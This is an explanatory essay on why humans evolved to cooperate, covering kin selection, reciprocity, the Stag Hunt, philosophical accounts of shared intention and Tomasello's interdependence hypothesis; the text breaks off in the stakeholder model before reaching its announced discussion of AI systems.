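# Why humans evolved to cooperate, how shared intentionality supports it, and what this means for AI systems that work with people

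## What needs explaining about human cooperation?

Humans cooperate with non-relatives far more than other primates do. For example, two strangers might carry a table up a staircase together, even if it belongs to only one of them. One walks backwards at the front while the other steers, and they use a word or a nod to agree when to lift and when to rest. Neither expects the other to leave halfway for something better, and if one did, the other would feel entitled to complain.

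Chimpanzees can manage the physical part of cooperation. Melis and Rossano (2022), in *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, describe a classic experiment in which chimpanzees had to pull in a heavy box together. Two of them reached out to partners who would not pull, and touched or grabbed them by the shoulder. Some partners may have lost interest because the other animal kept taking the reward. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* argues that all monkey and ape societies depend on cooperation, since living in a group is already a shared defence against predators. Apes also form coalitions and fight side by side against a rival, which Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, calls their simplest and most widespread form of collaboration.

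Humans differ from other great apes in whom they cooperate with and what they cooperate on. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) points out that chimpanzees are hostile to strangers at the borders of their range, and that great apes nearly always gather and eat their food individually, even when they travel together. The one possible exception is monkey hunting by some groups of chimpanzees. Humans, by contrast, get food together, bring it home, and share it with people who didn't help get it.

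### Why costly help is a puzzle

Biologists distinguish two kinds of cooperation. In mutualism, every participant gains directly, as when two people move a table that they own together and neither could move alone. Altruism, in the evolutionary sense, is help that reduces the helper's number of offspring and increases someone else's. Because only offspring count, a warm feeling afterwards does not offset the helper's loss, and a kind motive does not make an act altruistic.

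Altruism is much harder to explain. Suppose an inherited tendency leads its bearers to give up *c* offspring so that others can have *b* more. Neighbours without the tendency get the benefit without giving up any offspring, so they leave more descendants, and over generations the tendency dies out. Biologists have three standard explanations for how altruism can evolve despite this.

In William Hamilton's theory of kin selection, a gene for helping can spread because the relatives it helps may also carry it. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives his condition as *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is the genetic relatedness of helper and recipient, *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8, so selection favors giving up one offspring if it lets a sibling raise more than two extra,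 or a cousin more than eight. Sterile worker ants, which help the queen breed and never breed themselves, are the textbook example.

Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated animals can cooperate through direct reciprocity, in which the recipient of a favour returns it later. This works only if the two are likely enough to meet again. Suppose the chance of another meeting after each one is *w*, and a cheated partner never helps again. Two reliable helpers each gain *b* − *c* per meeting, over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) meetings, while a cheat gains *b* once and then nothing. Helping does better when *wb* > *c*. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's, with *w* in place of relatedness.

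Reputation extends the idea to third parties. Someone who sees or hears of a generous act may later help the person who did it, or choose that person as a partner. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when a third party returns a favour. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* lists indirect reciprocity and theories of partner markets among the formal accounts of how animals should behave once reputations exist.

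Kinship, reciprocity and reputation all operate in human life. In studies of who helps whom in real communities, kinship is usually an important predictor, according to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, but people also cooperate with many others who are not kin, and reciprocity and reputation matter about as much. Tomasello and colleagues argue that kinship and reciprocity cannot fully explain why humans came to live so differently from other primates, because both are important to almost all primates. Reciprocity also does not explain help that people give without requiring anything in return. The comparison with other primates is a weaker argument against reputation, which can have far more influence in a species whose members talk about one another. Tomasello and colleagues keep reputation in their own account, in the sense of being known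 as a good partner.

### Why it paid, and what goes on in the helper's head

Kin selection, reciprocity and reputation explain how natural selection could have favored helping, but not what the helper wants or thinks. A mother feeds her child without first calculating that their relatedness, *r*, is 1/2. Biologists call questions about evolutionary function "ultimate" and questions about psychological mechanism, including motives and thoughts, "proximate".

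People easily confuse the function of cooperation with the motive for it, usually by reading a selfish function as a selfish motive. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* finds this mistake in writers who treat Trivers's reciprocal altruists as shrewd calculators. Trivers himself suggested that moral anger at cheats could drive reciprocity, and anger does not require calculation. People can also make the opposite mistake and read a motive as a function. An experiment in which toddlers help gladly is evidence about their motives, but it does not show what those motives did for the toddlers' ancestors.

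A motive can also persist after its benefit has gone. This is the main idea behind what Tomasello and colleagues call the Big Mistake Hypothesis, which they do not accept as the full explanation. On this view, human generosity evolved in small groups where nearly everyone was either a relative or an acquaintance who could repay a favour or tell others about it. In a modern city, the same feelings lead people to help a stranger with a table, even though they will never see that stranger again.

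A good account of function must also identify a benefit that greater cooperation brought to our ancestors when they were still much like other apes. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that natural selection cannot favor a trait for benefits that only come later. Cities, science and trade are advantages of cooperation today, but they did not exist when the human and chimpanzee lines split, so they cannot explain why only one line became more cooperative.

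### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

The possible explanations depend on what kind of problem cooperation posed. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models that lead to different explanations.

Researchers most often model cooperation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the same table applies to the partner.

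| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Do not help** | 3 | 0 |

A player earns 1 more by not helping, whatever the partner does. If both players act on this, they get 0 each, although they would have got 2 each by helping. Trust does not solve the problem, because a player who is certain that the partner will help still earns 1 more by not helping. Something from outside the single game has to change the payoffs: relatedness, future meetings, reputation or punishment.

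The Stag Hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone. Together they can catch a stag, and each one's share is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing.

| | Partner goes for the stag | Partner goes for a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Go for the stag** | 3 | 0 |
| **Go for a hare** | 1 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, each hunter does best by going for the same animal as their partner, so nobody gains by letting down a partner who goes for the stag. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares are both stable outcomes, but the stag is better for everybody. The cooperation is mutualistic, and the only obstacle is doubt about what the other person will do, which is why economists also call this the assurance game.

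The more each hunter gives up by going for the stag, the surer each needs to be that the other will come. If the partner comes with probability *p*, going for the stag earns 3*p* on average, while the hare earns 1 for certain. The stag is the better bet when 3*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/3. If the hare is worth 2 instead, the stag is still the best outcome for both hunters, but it is the better bet only when *p* > 2/3. A hunter who thinks the partner is as likely as not to come should therefore go for the stag in the first case and the hare in the second.

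*Let's Dance Together* describes an experiment with this structure. Each participant could take a sure $7 or choose an option that paid $10 if all their partners chose it too and nothing otherwise. Everyone would rather have $10 than $7, so the choice depended on what they expected their partners to do. The risky option beats the sure $7 on average only if the chance that all the partners join is above 70 percent. With two partners deciding independently, each would have to be about 84 percent likely to join, so assurance is harder to get in larger groups.

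Predicting whether the partner will come is hard, though, because it depends on what the partner expects the hunter to do, which depends on what the partner thinks the hunter expects, and so on. Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Strategies of Chimpanzees and Human Children in a Stag Hunt Game*, take up an answer from the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis that both hunters should abandon their hares once they know together that the stag is there, that both prefer it, and that it takes two. Humans can reach that point most directly by talking before they set off. Tomasello's notion of a joint goal, a goal of acting together that both partners know together they have, is meant for situations like this.

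Two anthropologists who commented on the 2012 paper by Tomasello and colleagues, Ian Gilby and Kristen Hawkes, doubted that the Stag Hunt model fits chimpanzees. Hawkes remarked that when a chimpanzee leaves a fig tree to chase a monkey, the figs don't run away. The arithmetic supports her. If a failed hunt leaves the animal with 0.9, because the fruit is still there and it has lost only some time, the stag is worth trying whenever the probability that the partner comes is above about 1/20. The ape can therefore set off without first making sure of a partner. Tomasello and colleagues replied that they meant the Stag Hunt as a metaphor, and that the thing lost could be energy, safety or time for mating. They also offered a human example, the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who get more from a joint hunt than from fishing alone but run a greater risk. The reply keeps the model applicable,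 but if almost any loss can count as the hare, calling an activity a Stag Hunt explains little until somebody estimates how large the loss was. Nobody has a direct measurement of that loss for extinct foragers.

A second difficulty is free riding, which means sharing the benefits without sharing the work. If only two hunters are present and the stag takes both, a free rider goes hungry too. If four are present and only two are needed, each has a reason to hang back, and something like the Prisoner's Dilemma returns. Tomasello and colleagues suppose that early teams were so small that the problem hardly arose. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in another comment on the paper, thought this dismissed the problem too easily. Even when a team needs every member, each would rather someone else stood closest to the leopard, and the team fails whenever one member slips.

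If ancestral cooperation was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma, it could evolve only with some way of restraining cheats. If it was mostly a Stag Hunt with a valuable hare, individuals benefited from reading their partners, signaling to them, and being reliable. Tomasello and colleagues favor the Stag Hunt model, but Sterelny's objection suggests that some control of cheats also had to come early.

### Why researchers compare apes with young children

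Michael Tomasello is a psychologist who studies social cognition, learning and communication in children and great apes. He was codirector of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig when he gave his lectures *Origins of Human Cooperation* (2008), and later moved to Duke University. He and his colleagues hold that human ancestors came to depend on partners for food, and that this favoured an ability and a wish to act, attend and think together as a "we", which they call shared intentionality. Much of their evidence comes from giving apes and children the same problem. Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* describes a test in which two toddlers in a Leipzig laboratory have to pull both ends of a rope at once to bring gummy bears within reach. If only one pulls, the rope comes loose and both get nothing. Pairs of chimpanzees at Leipzig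 Zoo face the same task, with fruit as the prize.

Researchers study living apes to learn how human cooperation evolved because fossils show little about the kind of society an animal lived in. A trait that humans share with the other great apes was probably present in their last common ancestor, and a trait found only in humans probably arose later. Researchers compare apes with children rather than adults because adults have had decades of rules, schooling and practice. Duguid and colleagues note that four-year-olds facing a Stag Hunt have less experience of such problems than adults and fewer ready-made conventions for solving them. Even so, these children have some of both, having spent four years among cooperative adults.

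Comparing humans with other apes can also separate particular skills from general intelligence. Tomasello and Moll (2010) discuss a large battery of tests that researchers gave to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the apes on physical problems and far better on social ones, which counts against the idea that humans have more of every mental ability. Tomasello and Moll also suggest that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much as an ape does. Nobody can run that experiment, and the tests support only the narrower claim that two-year-olds are ahead of apes on social problems.

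These tests are weaker evidence about extinct ancestors than about the living species tested. Chimpanzees are not ancestors of humans, and their line has been evolving separately for just as long. Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017), in *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, put the split between the human and chimpanzee lines at about 8 million years ago and that between chimpanzees and bonobos at about 2 million. They conclude from the muscles of the head, neck and forelimb that bonobos are the better model of the common ancestor. Morimoto, Nakatsukasa and colleagues (2018), in *Femoral ontogeny in humans and great apes*, describe a continuing debate over whether the ancestor resembled any living African ape. The question matters here because bonobos are more tolerant than chimpanzees around food and cooperate better to get it. If the ancestor was more like a bonobo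 in this respect, human cooperation required less evolutionary change, though muscles cannot settle how the ancestor behaved.

Comparisons between humans and apes also depend on which humans and which apes researchers test. In *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch objects that most claims of human uniqueness rest on comparing white, middle-class Westerners with captive chimpanzees. A zoo chimpanzee has never had to hunt for food. If it fails to coordinate with a partner, the cause may be its species or its upbringing, and researchers cannot tell which from a single comparison. Studies of wild apes and of children in other societies can help separate the two explanations.

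Even if a difference between children and apes survived all such checks, it would show only that something changed in the human or the ape lineage in the last several million years. It would not show when in that period the change happened or what caused it. Tomasello and colleagues treat the order in which abilities appear in childhood as a hint of the order in which they evolved, and children do collaborate with a partner before they enforce rules on a group. But they acknowledge that children might have to learn these abilities in that order whatever the evolutionary history. They call their account speculative and base it on the fit between the skills found in children but not in apes and the demands that hunting with a partner would have made.

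## What does it mean to share an intention?

When two people carry a table upstairs, each intends to move their own hands and feet, yet we naturally say that *they* intend to get the table upstairs. Philosophers disagree about what makes that statement about the pair true. Intending something means having settled on it and planning around it, but a pair of people has no mind of its own to settle on anything. Tomasello takes ideas from the philosophers Michael Bratman, Margaret Gilbert and John Searle, who explain shared intention in different ways, and some of the problems with his theory come from combining their ideas.

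### Painting a house together

One of Bratman's examples is two people painting a house together. Call them Ana and Ben. Bratman builds their shared intention out of intentions that each of them has as an individual. Satne and Salice (2020), in *Shared Intentionality and the Cooperative Evolutionary Hypothesis*, set out his conditions, which come to this for Ana and Ben:

- Ana intends that the two of them paint the house, and so does Ben.
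- Each intends this to happen partly because of the other's intention, and so without coercion.
- Each intends it to happen through subplans that mesh.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.
- While they work, each responds to what the other does, in ways that keep them on course for a painted house.
- Each is committed to helping the other.

Subplans mesh if both people can carry them out. If Ana plans to paint every wall red and Ben plans to paint every wall blue, their plans do not mesh. They can share the intention before choosing a colour, but each has to intend that their plans end up fitting together. They can also have different reasons. Ana may like a bright house while Ben hopes to sell it.

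Gilbert thinks that no set of individual intentions is enough to make a shared intention. In her account, people act together when they jointly commit to endorse a goal as a body and then combine their actions to reach it. A joint commitment is more than Ana's commitment plus Ben's. If Ana decides alone to paint her fence, she can drop the plan whenever she likes. But once she and Ben have each shown that they are ready to paint the house together, neither can cancel the commitment alone. Ben owes Ana his part, and Ana has the standing to rebuke him if he doesn't do it. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert argues that a good account should explain why each party owes the other something, and should allow a shared intention to exist without matching personal ones. She thinks accounts like Bratman's fail this test.

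Searle agrees with Gilbert that individual intentions do not add up to a shared one, but he thinks the missing element is in each person's mind. Ana has a we-intention, "we are painting the house", and derives from it her own intention to paint the front wall as her part. Suppose instead that two neighbours each own half of a house. Each plans to paint their own half, knows that the other plans to do the same, and is glad of it. Nothing is secret and the whole house gets painted, but the neighbours are not painting it together. For Searle, they lack we-intentions, which are a different kind of intention from individual ones. Bratman can agree that something is missing but explain it by what each neighbour intends, since neither intends that *the two of them* paint the house.

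The three accounts give different verdicts when something goes wrong.

| What happens | Bratman | Gilbert | Searle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben agree to paint, then each privately gives up the idea | They no longer share an intention | They share it until they call it off together | Neither has a we-intention any more |
| Ben leaves at noon to go swimming, without a word | The shared intention ends; Ana may have a moral complaint, for example because she relied on him | Ben has broken a joint commitment, and Ana can rebuke him for that alone | The we-intention does not by itself settle what Ben owes |
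| Ana believes they are painting together, but Ben is only testing a brush | They share no intention | They have no joint commitment | Ana has a we-intention, though Ben does not |

Gilbert and Bratman have argued over a case like the one in which Ben leaves. Gilbert finds it obvious that a walker who turns back halfway up a hill has let a companion down, and she concludes that commitment is part of walking together. Bratman answers that once one walker has changed his mind, the two no longer share an intention to reach the top. *Intuitions about joint commitment* tested the question with controlled scenarios, given to people with no stake in the argument. Their answers hinted at some link between commitment and joint action, but gave no evidence that people consider commitment essential to it. This weakens Gilbert's appeal to what everybody understands about acting together. It doesn't affect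 another defence, from her *Simple theory of acting together*, that a single notion explains a great deal, including the sense of unity people feel in a team. Her account does require a kind of commitment that isn't needed to explain a person acting alone. Bratman's account avoids this, but needs a longer list of conditions.

In *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, Kaufmann (2026) separates two claims in Searle's account: that collective intentions do not reduce to individual ones, and that many social animals have them. Hannes Rakoczy and Tomasello objected to the claim about animals because they think Searle overlooks the difference between coordinating with others and intending something together with them. Kaufmann defends that claim and credits some other animals with collective intentions, but she rejects irreducibility and thinks individual intentions of Bratman's kind are enough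 to build collective ones.

### Tomasello's joint goal

For the simplest case, Tomasello stays close to Bratman and shortens the list. Satne, in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, gives his three conditions for two people with a joint goal, here the goal of painting the house:

1. Ana has the goal of painting the house together with Ben.
2. Ben has the goal of painting the house together with Ana.
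3. They know in common ground that they both have this goal.

The Stag Hunt shows why Tomasello requires all three conditions. Two hunters who each want a stag might still hunt separately. Even if each wants to hunt it with the other, both might keep hunting hares because neither can count on the other to come.

A joint goal also gives partners a reason to engage in what psychologists call joint attention, in which they attend to the same things and know that they are doing so. Ana and Ben both watch the wall, but Ana, on the ladder, sees that the gutter is leaking, and Ben, on the ground, sees a patch that she has missed. Each has a perspective on something they both know they are looking at. They also have different roles, which they have to fit together and could in principle swap. When Ben points to the missed patch, he tells Ana something useful for her role, which Tomasello calls cooperative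 communication.

Because either partner may be tempted to leave, they may begin with a joint commitment. Ana asks, "Shall we do the front today?" and Ben says, "Sure." Tomasello takes this idea from Gilbert, who holds that people act together only if they have made a joint commitment, though they may do so without words. Tomasello thinks partners can have a joint goal without a joint commitment, but that making one strengthens the goal.

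All this belongs to joint intentionality, which lasts only as long as a particular activity between particular partners. Ana and Ben's "we" can end when they finish painting. Collective intentionality is the lasting form, and it includes people who have never met. If every household in their town repaints its front white before each spring fair, Ana can rely on a stranger who grew up there to know this, although the two have no shared past. Their common ground comes from belonging to the same group. Tomasello holds that joint intentionality came first in human evolution and also develops first in children, with collective intentionality beginning at about age three.

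### "I know that you know that I know"

The common-ground condition can lead to an endless series of confirmations. Suppose Ana leaves a note on Ben's door proposing to start painting at nine on Saturday, and neither wants to turn up alone. Ben reads the note, but Ana doesn't know that he has, so she might stay at home. Ben realises this and puts a tick on her door. Ana finds the tick and now knows that Ben has read her note, but Ben doesn't know that she has found it, so he might still stay at home. She could confirm with another note, but then she wouldn't know whether he had seen that one. However many notes they exchange, whoever sent the last one can't be sure that the other has seen it.

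People can usually paint a house together without first working through an endless series of thoughts about what the other knows. If Ana proposes the plan across a table and Ben looks at her and nods, both witness the same event and each sees the other witnessing it. This gives Ana grounds for believing that Ben knows, that he knows she knows, and so on, though she doesn't have to think through any of these steps. Common ground stops the regress by replacing an infinite list of thoughts with a situation that would support each of them.

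According to Satne and Salice, Tomasello accepts that partners can often rely on common ground in this way. But he also argues that common ground has an underlying recursive structure, meaning that it depends on the ability to think about thoughts about thoughts. His evidence is that people fall back on such thinking when there is a conflict. For example, if Ben may have been nodding at a waiter, Ana has to ask herself whether he knows that she took the nod as a yes.

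This argument is weaker than it looks, because adults may use recursive reasoning to repair a misunderstanding without having used it when the nod succeeded. A creature that lacked the ability might still have understood the nod. A toddler, for example, might manage the easy cases but not know what to do when one goes wrong.

### From a joint goal to an obligation

Nodding in agreement to a proposal seems to change what a person may do next. *The moral psychology of obligation* (Tomasello, 2020) aims to explain two features of this change. An obligation feels coercive, as in "I don't want to, but I have to". It also holds between people, so when one person breaks it, the other protests and the first apologizes or offers an excuse.

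Tomasello begins with ancestors who needed partners in order to eat. They had to choose good partners and be worth choosing themselves (partner choice). They also tried to improve the partners they had. Other animals do this by punishing, but he suggests that early humans protested first, which gave the offender a chance to do better before losing the partnership. A protest works only if the offender accepts it as fair. Tomasello thinks joint activity makes this possible because partners learn what each role requires of anyone who fills it, and so come to see each other as equals. If Ben agreed to paint the back wall but went swimming, he can look at himself as Ana does and judge that he deserves her complaint. The "we" that set the standard includes him, an idea Tomasello writes as "we > me". In his view, people feel obligation when they turn this pressure on themselves in advance, and guilt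 when they do so afterwards.

Tomasello rejects two simpler explanations. The first is that collaboration makes children fonder of their partners. That might explain why they share more with them, but not why they share equally or why a child protests that "one must" pull the rope. It also wouldn't explain why three-year-olds who have agreed to play a game with an adult usually acknowledge that they are leaving when they go to play a better one. The second explanation is reciprocity. A favour can make its recipient grateful and willing to return it, but it creates an obligation only if the recipient accepts that the giver has a claim. Tomasello thinks that people accept such claims only when they see themselves as part of a "we".

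In a commentary on the article, Bratman questioned the step from the pressure that "we" exert to a sense of obligation, because he distinguishes two versions of that pressure. On his own theory, partners could feel pressure without owing each other anything. If Ben has said he will bring the primer, he has a reason to bring it simply because their plan fails without it. Ana may also have a moral claim on him, perhaps because she turned down other help, but Bratman thinks such claims often accompany a shared intention without being part of it.

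For Gilbert there is no such step to explain, because owing each other something is part of being jointly committed. In *Creature construction and the morality of shared agency*, a reply to Bratman, she imagines a firm that manufactures creatures who make joint commitments. A customer who cares mainly about efficiency chooses this firm because its creatures will owe each other help and be open to rebuke if they don't give it. Gilbert says the concepts involved are not specifically moral. Ana and Ben could owe it to each other to do their parts in painting over a neighbour's mural, even though morally neither should touch it. If she is right, Tomasello can't explain morality just by explaining how partners became answerable to each other.

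In *A hard choice for Tomasello* (2020), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that this disagreement leaves Tomasello with a dilemma. Bratman's model makes obligation too difficult to explain, because it starts from plans and Tomasello has to find the source of obligation somewhere else. Gilbert's model makes it too easy, since the commitments it starts from already include the obligation he set out to explain.

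Tomasello replied that obligations come in degrees. Children and early humans could have started with collaboration of Bratman's kind, strengthened it with looks that made it clear they depended on each other, and later made explicit agreements. In one experiment, an adult only looked at a child and then at a "stag" that neither could get alone. The child went after the stag, and often scolded the adult for slacking. Explicit agreements bind people more tightly because they remove excuses such as "I didn't know you were counting on me". A promise to join a party of thirty binds less than a promise to a single partner, since nobody depends much on one guest.

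The idea that obligations come in degrees explains well why some are stronger than others. It is less successful on Pettit's question, because it doesn't explain how an expectation becomes even the weakest claim. If Ana expects Ben at nine and he doesn't come, she is disappointed, and more so the more she has relied on him. But bad weather could disappoint her just as much, and she would not blame it. Tomasello's idea that partners see each other as equals explains more here, because it gives Ben a reason to judge himself as he would judge Ana.

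Stephen Darwall, a philosopher whose work on mutual accountability Tomasello builds on, thinks this account of obligation is incomplete. He argues that forcing someone to cooperate wrongs them before any "we" exists, so the wrong cannot come from the demands of that "we". Tomasello answered that he is explaining how people come to feel they ought to do things, and that no such explanation can establish what they ought to do. That answer is enough for an account of human evolution, though Darwall's objection would matter if Tomasello claimed to have shown that the obligations are real.

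In another commentary, David Dunning, Detlef Fetchenhauer and Thomas Schlösser test the claim that obligation needs a "we". They gave people $5 to keep or hand to a stranger they would never meet. If they handed it over, it grew to $20, and the stranger could keep everything or send $10 back. Handing over the money pays on average only if the chance of getting $10 back is above 50 percent. Participants put that chance at 40 to 50 percent on average, but clear majorities handed over the money, and they said it was more something they should do than something they wanted to do. They had no joint goal or agreement with the stranger. Tomasello's theory can still accommodate this result through collective intentionality, since the stranger may count as a member of the same group. But if any stranger can count, it is hard to say which result would contradict the theory. A fairer test would vary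 whether participants believe the stranger belongs to their group.

### Does it ask too much of a toddler?

At 18 months, children can play simple games that need two people, and they protest when the adult stops. Tomasello and the psychologist Felix Warneken, who studied these games together, treat them as shared intentional activity in Bratman's sense. Many critics, including the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, think this credits toddlers with far too much thought. Bratman requires each partner to have intentions about the other's intentions and beliefs about the other's beliefs, but children usually don't pass the standard false-belief test until about four. Indirect tests suggest that some of the ability appears much earlier, though psychologists still dispute what those tests measure. Satne and Salice point out that even if it does, the problem remains, because common knowledge requires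 beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, which would still be hard for a young child.

The objection is about circularity as well as dates. Tomasello uses cooperation to explain how humans acquired their special ways of thinking, and how each child acquires them. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and others suggest that children may learn what intentions are partly by doing things with other people. If so, joint action cannot require children to have a sophisticated understanding of intentions already. Satne finds the same circularity in Tomasello's account of objective thought, the ability to think of things as being a certain way whoever is looking. Tomasello says this ability developed out of joint intentionality, in which partners compare perspectives. But to understand that Ana and Ben have two perspectives on one wall, a child seems to need the idea of a wall that is there for both of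 them, which is already a thought about something objective.

Bratman can answer the objection. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie notes that he offers his conditions as sufficient for sharing an intention, not as necessary, so toddlers may share intentions in some simpler way. Tomasello and Warneken can't give the same answer, because they apply the conditions to toddlers.

Satne and Salice propose a simpler account, in which infants take part in a "we" through three abilities before they can represent anybody's mental states. They tend to match the behaviour of people around them and are sensitive to approval. They also coordinate their bodies with others. At two to four months, babies already adjust their posture to the way their carer usually picks them up. Finally, they perceive some emotions directly in a face or a movement, without working out what lies behind it. Language and more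 complicated forms of group life build on these abilities later.

They argue that their account, unlike Bratman's, also explains why toddlers who have got the ball out of the tube with an adult often try to start again, although they have already reached the goal. This is a weaker point against Bratman than they suggest. His condition is that each partner intends that the two of them do something together, and playing can be what they do together. A child who wants to play with the adult has good reason to put the ball back in.

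A greater difficulty for the simpler account is that it may include too much. A young ape clinging to its mother also adjusts its body to hers. If that kind of coordination is enough for a "we", sharing intentions does not distinguish humans from apes. If the child also has to see the adult as belonging to the same group, as Satne and Salice say when they explain why toddlers help, the account again requires some of the thinking they hoped to do without. Kaufmann accepts that sharing intentions does not distinguish humans from apes. She keeps Bratman's structure of interlocking plans but argues that an animal can hold such plans without concepts or language, and she credits some wild chimpanzees with them. Tomasello cannot accept this without giving up his claim that only humans share intentions.

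Tomasello's best reply is to require less of toddlers, though still more than apes can do. Children begin to understand other people's goals at around their first birthday, years before they pass the standard tests about beliefs. A one-year-old could therefore want to roll a ball *with* someone, understand that the other person wants this too, and notice from the looks they exchange that the wish is openly shared, all without having a belief about a belief. Recursive thinking could develop later, as the child meets cases in which looks mislead. This avoids the circularity, because the initial ability is simpler than the one it helps to produce. It also fits the gradual account in Tomasello's 2020 reply, except that children must start with something less demanding than the Bratman-style collaboration he described there. Experiments would then need to test whether toddlers treat what they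 and a partner have openly shared differently from what each merely happens to know.

### Are infants already second persons?

In *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) accept the main idea of shared intentionality but think Tomasello dates part of children's development too late. In *Becoming Human* (2019), he says that one- and two-year-olds are not yet "second-personal agents", Darwall's term for people who can make claims on each other and answer for what they do. A one-year-old who pulls her mother's hair does not apologise, and Tomasello concludes that children relate to others as second persons only from about three.

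Moll and colleagues agree about the hair but think the standard is too high. From two or three months, babies smile and coo at people and expect a response. Babies become upset when an adult in an experiment suddenly holds a still, blank face. At 9 to 12 months, infants look at an object with somebody and exchange a knowing look about it. Moll and colleagues interpret this as an "I" addressing a "you", and they point out that Tomasello himself describes joint attention this way.

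This dispute is partly about terminology. Both sides agree that infants seek a response and that three-year-olds can hold someone to an agreement, and Tomasello could reserve "second person" for the later ability without changing any of his evidence. The substantive disagreement is about whether relating to someone as "you" comes before collaboration or develops through it. Tomasello holds that children construct their sense of "I", "you" and "we" with adult partners over their first years, largely by working together. If a baby of three months already addresses people and expects them to answer, collaboration does not create that relationship and can at most add commitments and standards to it. The baby's distress at a blank face shows that she expected a response, but not that she thinks the adult owed her one.

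## How could depending on partners for food have made humans cooperative?

Tomasello's explanation of obligation starts with ancestors who needed partners to get food. It rests on what he and his colleagues call the interdependence hypothesis, which has two steps. First, small parties of foragers came to depend on one another and began to form joint goals. Much later, the members of whole cultural groups came to depend on one another too.

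Tomasello and colleagues begin with mutualism, in which both partners benefit, rather than altruism. They then explain why people would make sacrifices to help each other. A hunter who will need a partner tomorrow has a selfish interest in keeping that partner alive.

### From scavenging to hunting together

The first step began about 2 million years ago, when our genus, *Homo*, was emerging. The climate was getting cooler and drier, and open country was spreading. Ground-living monkeys multiplied there and competed with early humans for plant food. Early humans could also eat carcasses left by large predators, but it took several individuals to defend one from other carnivores. Those who could feed beside others without fighting would have eaten more.

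Later, these scavengers began to hunt and gather with partners, and eventually they could not get enough food any other way. Tomasello and colleagues call this obligate collaborative foraging. Once everyone needed partners, the individuals others preferred to work with left more offspring, so the motives and skills that made them good partners spread.

The dates are uncertain. In 2012 Tomasello and colleagues suggested that active hunting with partners perhaps began about 800,000 years ago with *Homo heidelbergensis*, an extinct human species. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) link the same species to about 400,000 years ago, and they think the new way of life was well established by then. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* dates the whole first step to about 2 million years ago.

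The evidence for the later stages includes signs that people were bringing large prey back to a home base by 400,000 to 200,000 years ago, but these signs don't show how many people hunted the animal or whether they agreed on a plan first. The evidence for the first stage is weaker still, since a drier climate gave early humans a reason to change their diet but did not force them to scavenge. Tomasello and colleagues call scavenging one possible response, and they admit that the fossil and archaeological record is far from settling any of the important issues.

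### What foragers had to get right

How foragers divide the food from a joint hunt decides whether they will hunt together again. Apes settle most disputes over food by dominance, so the stronger animal takes it. Suppose, as in the earlier Stag Hunt, that a stag is worth 3 to each of two hunters who share it equally, and a hare is worth 1. If the stronger hunter takes 5.5 and leaves 0.5, the weaker one would have done better with a hare and will hunt hares from then on. The stronger hunter then has to hunt hares too, and has 7.5 after three outings, compared with 9 if they had shared a stag equally each time.

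According to the interdependence hypothesis, selection therefore favoured individuals who tolerated others around food and showed restraint in taking it. Tomasello and colleagues suppose that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already varied in tolerance, as living chimpanzees do, so selection could act on that variation. They also suggest that scavengers who drove other species away from a carcass could have used the same tactic against a greedy member of their own group.

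Foragers also had to decide together whether to hunt. Chimpanzees lose little when a monkey hunt fails, so they can set off and hope that others follow. Tomasello and colleagues propose that early humans eventually had too much to lose from a failed hunt to take that risk. Individuals who could make sure they had a partner before setting off would then have wasted less effort.

According to the hypothesis, selection favoured the abilities involved in shared intentionality: forming joint goals, attending to things jointly, and pointing or miming to tell a partner something useful. Partners also had to understand each other's roles well enough to swap them. Tolerance and generosity don't require these abilities, since an animal can feed peacefully beside another without knowing what the other knows.

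The remaining problem was free riding, which becomes tempting when there are more hunters than a task requires. Tomasello and colleagues think partner choice kept it under control. Fewer people would forage with someone who lagged behind or took too much, and someone without a partner could not eat. On this account, selection would favour paying attention to how others behave, avoiding or punishing slackers, and caring about one's own reputation.

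Some living foragers choose partners in this way. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) describes Martu women in Australia's Western Desert, who hunt small animals, cook them at a common hearth and share the meat. The better hunters give away a larger proportion of their catch. The women say it is hard to find a partner who will split the catch evenly, and generous hunters tend to pair up with one another. This supports the claim that foragers choose partners for the way they share, but it is less useful as evidence of how partner choice began, because these women have a language and established customs of sharing, and small animals are not the kind of prey Tomasello and colleagues have in mind.

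### A stake in somebody else's survival

Hunters who help each other during a hunt gain at once. If one drops a spear, the other improves the chance of a kill by picking it up. To explain help at other times, Tomasello and colleagues use the stakeholder model of Gilbert Roberts, published in 2005. In this model, helping pays when

*s* × *B* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. The stake, *s*, is the amount the helper gains for each unit that the recipient gains.

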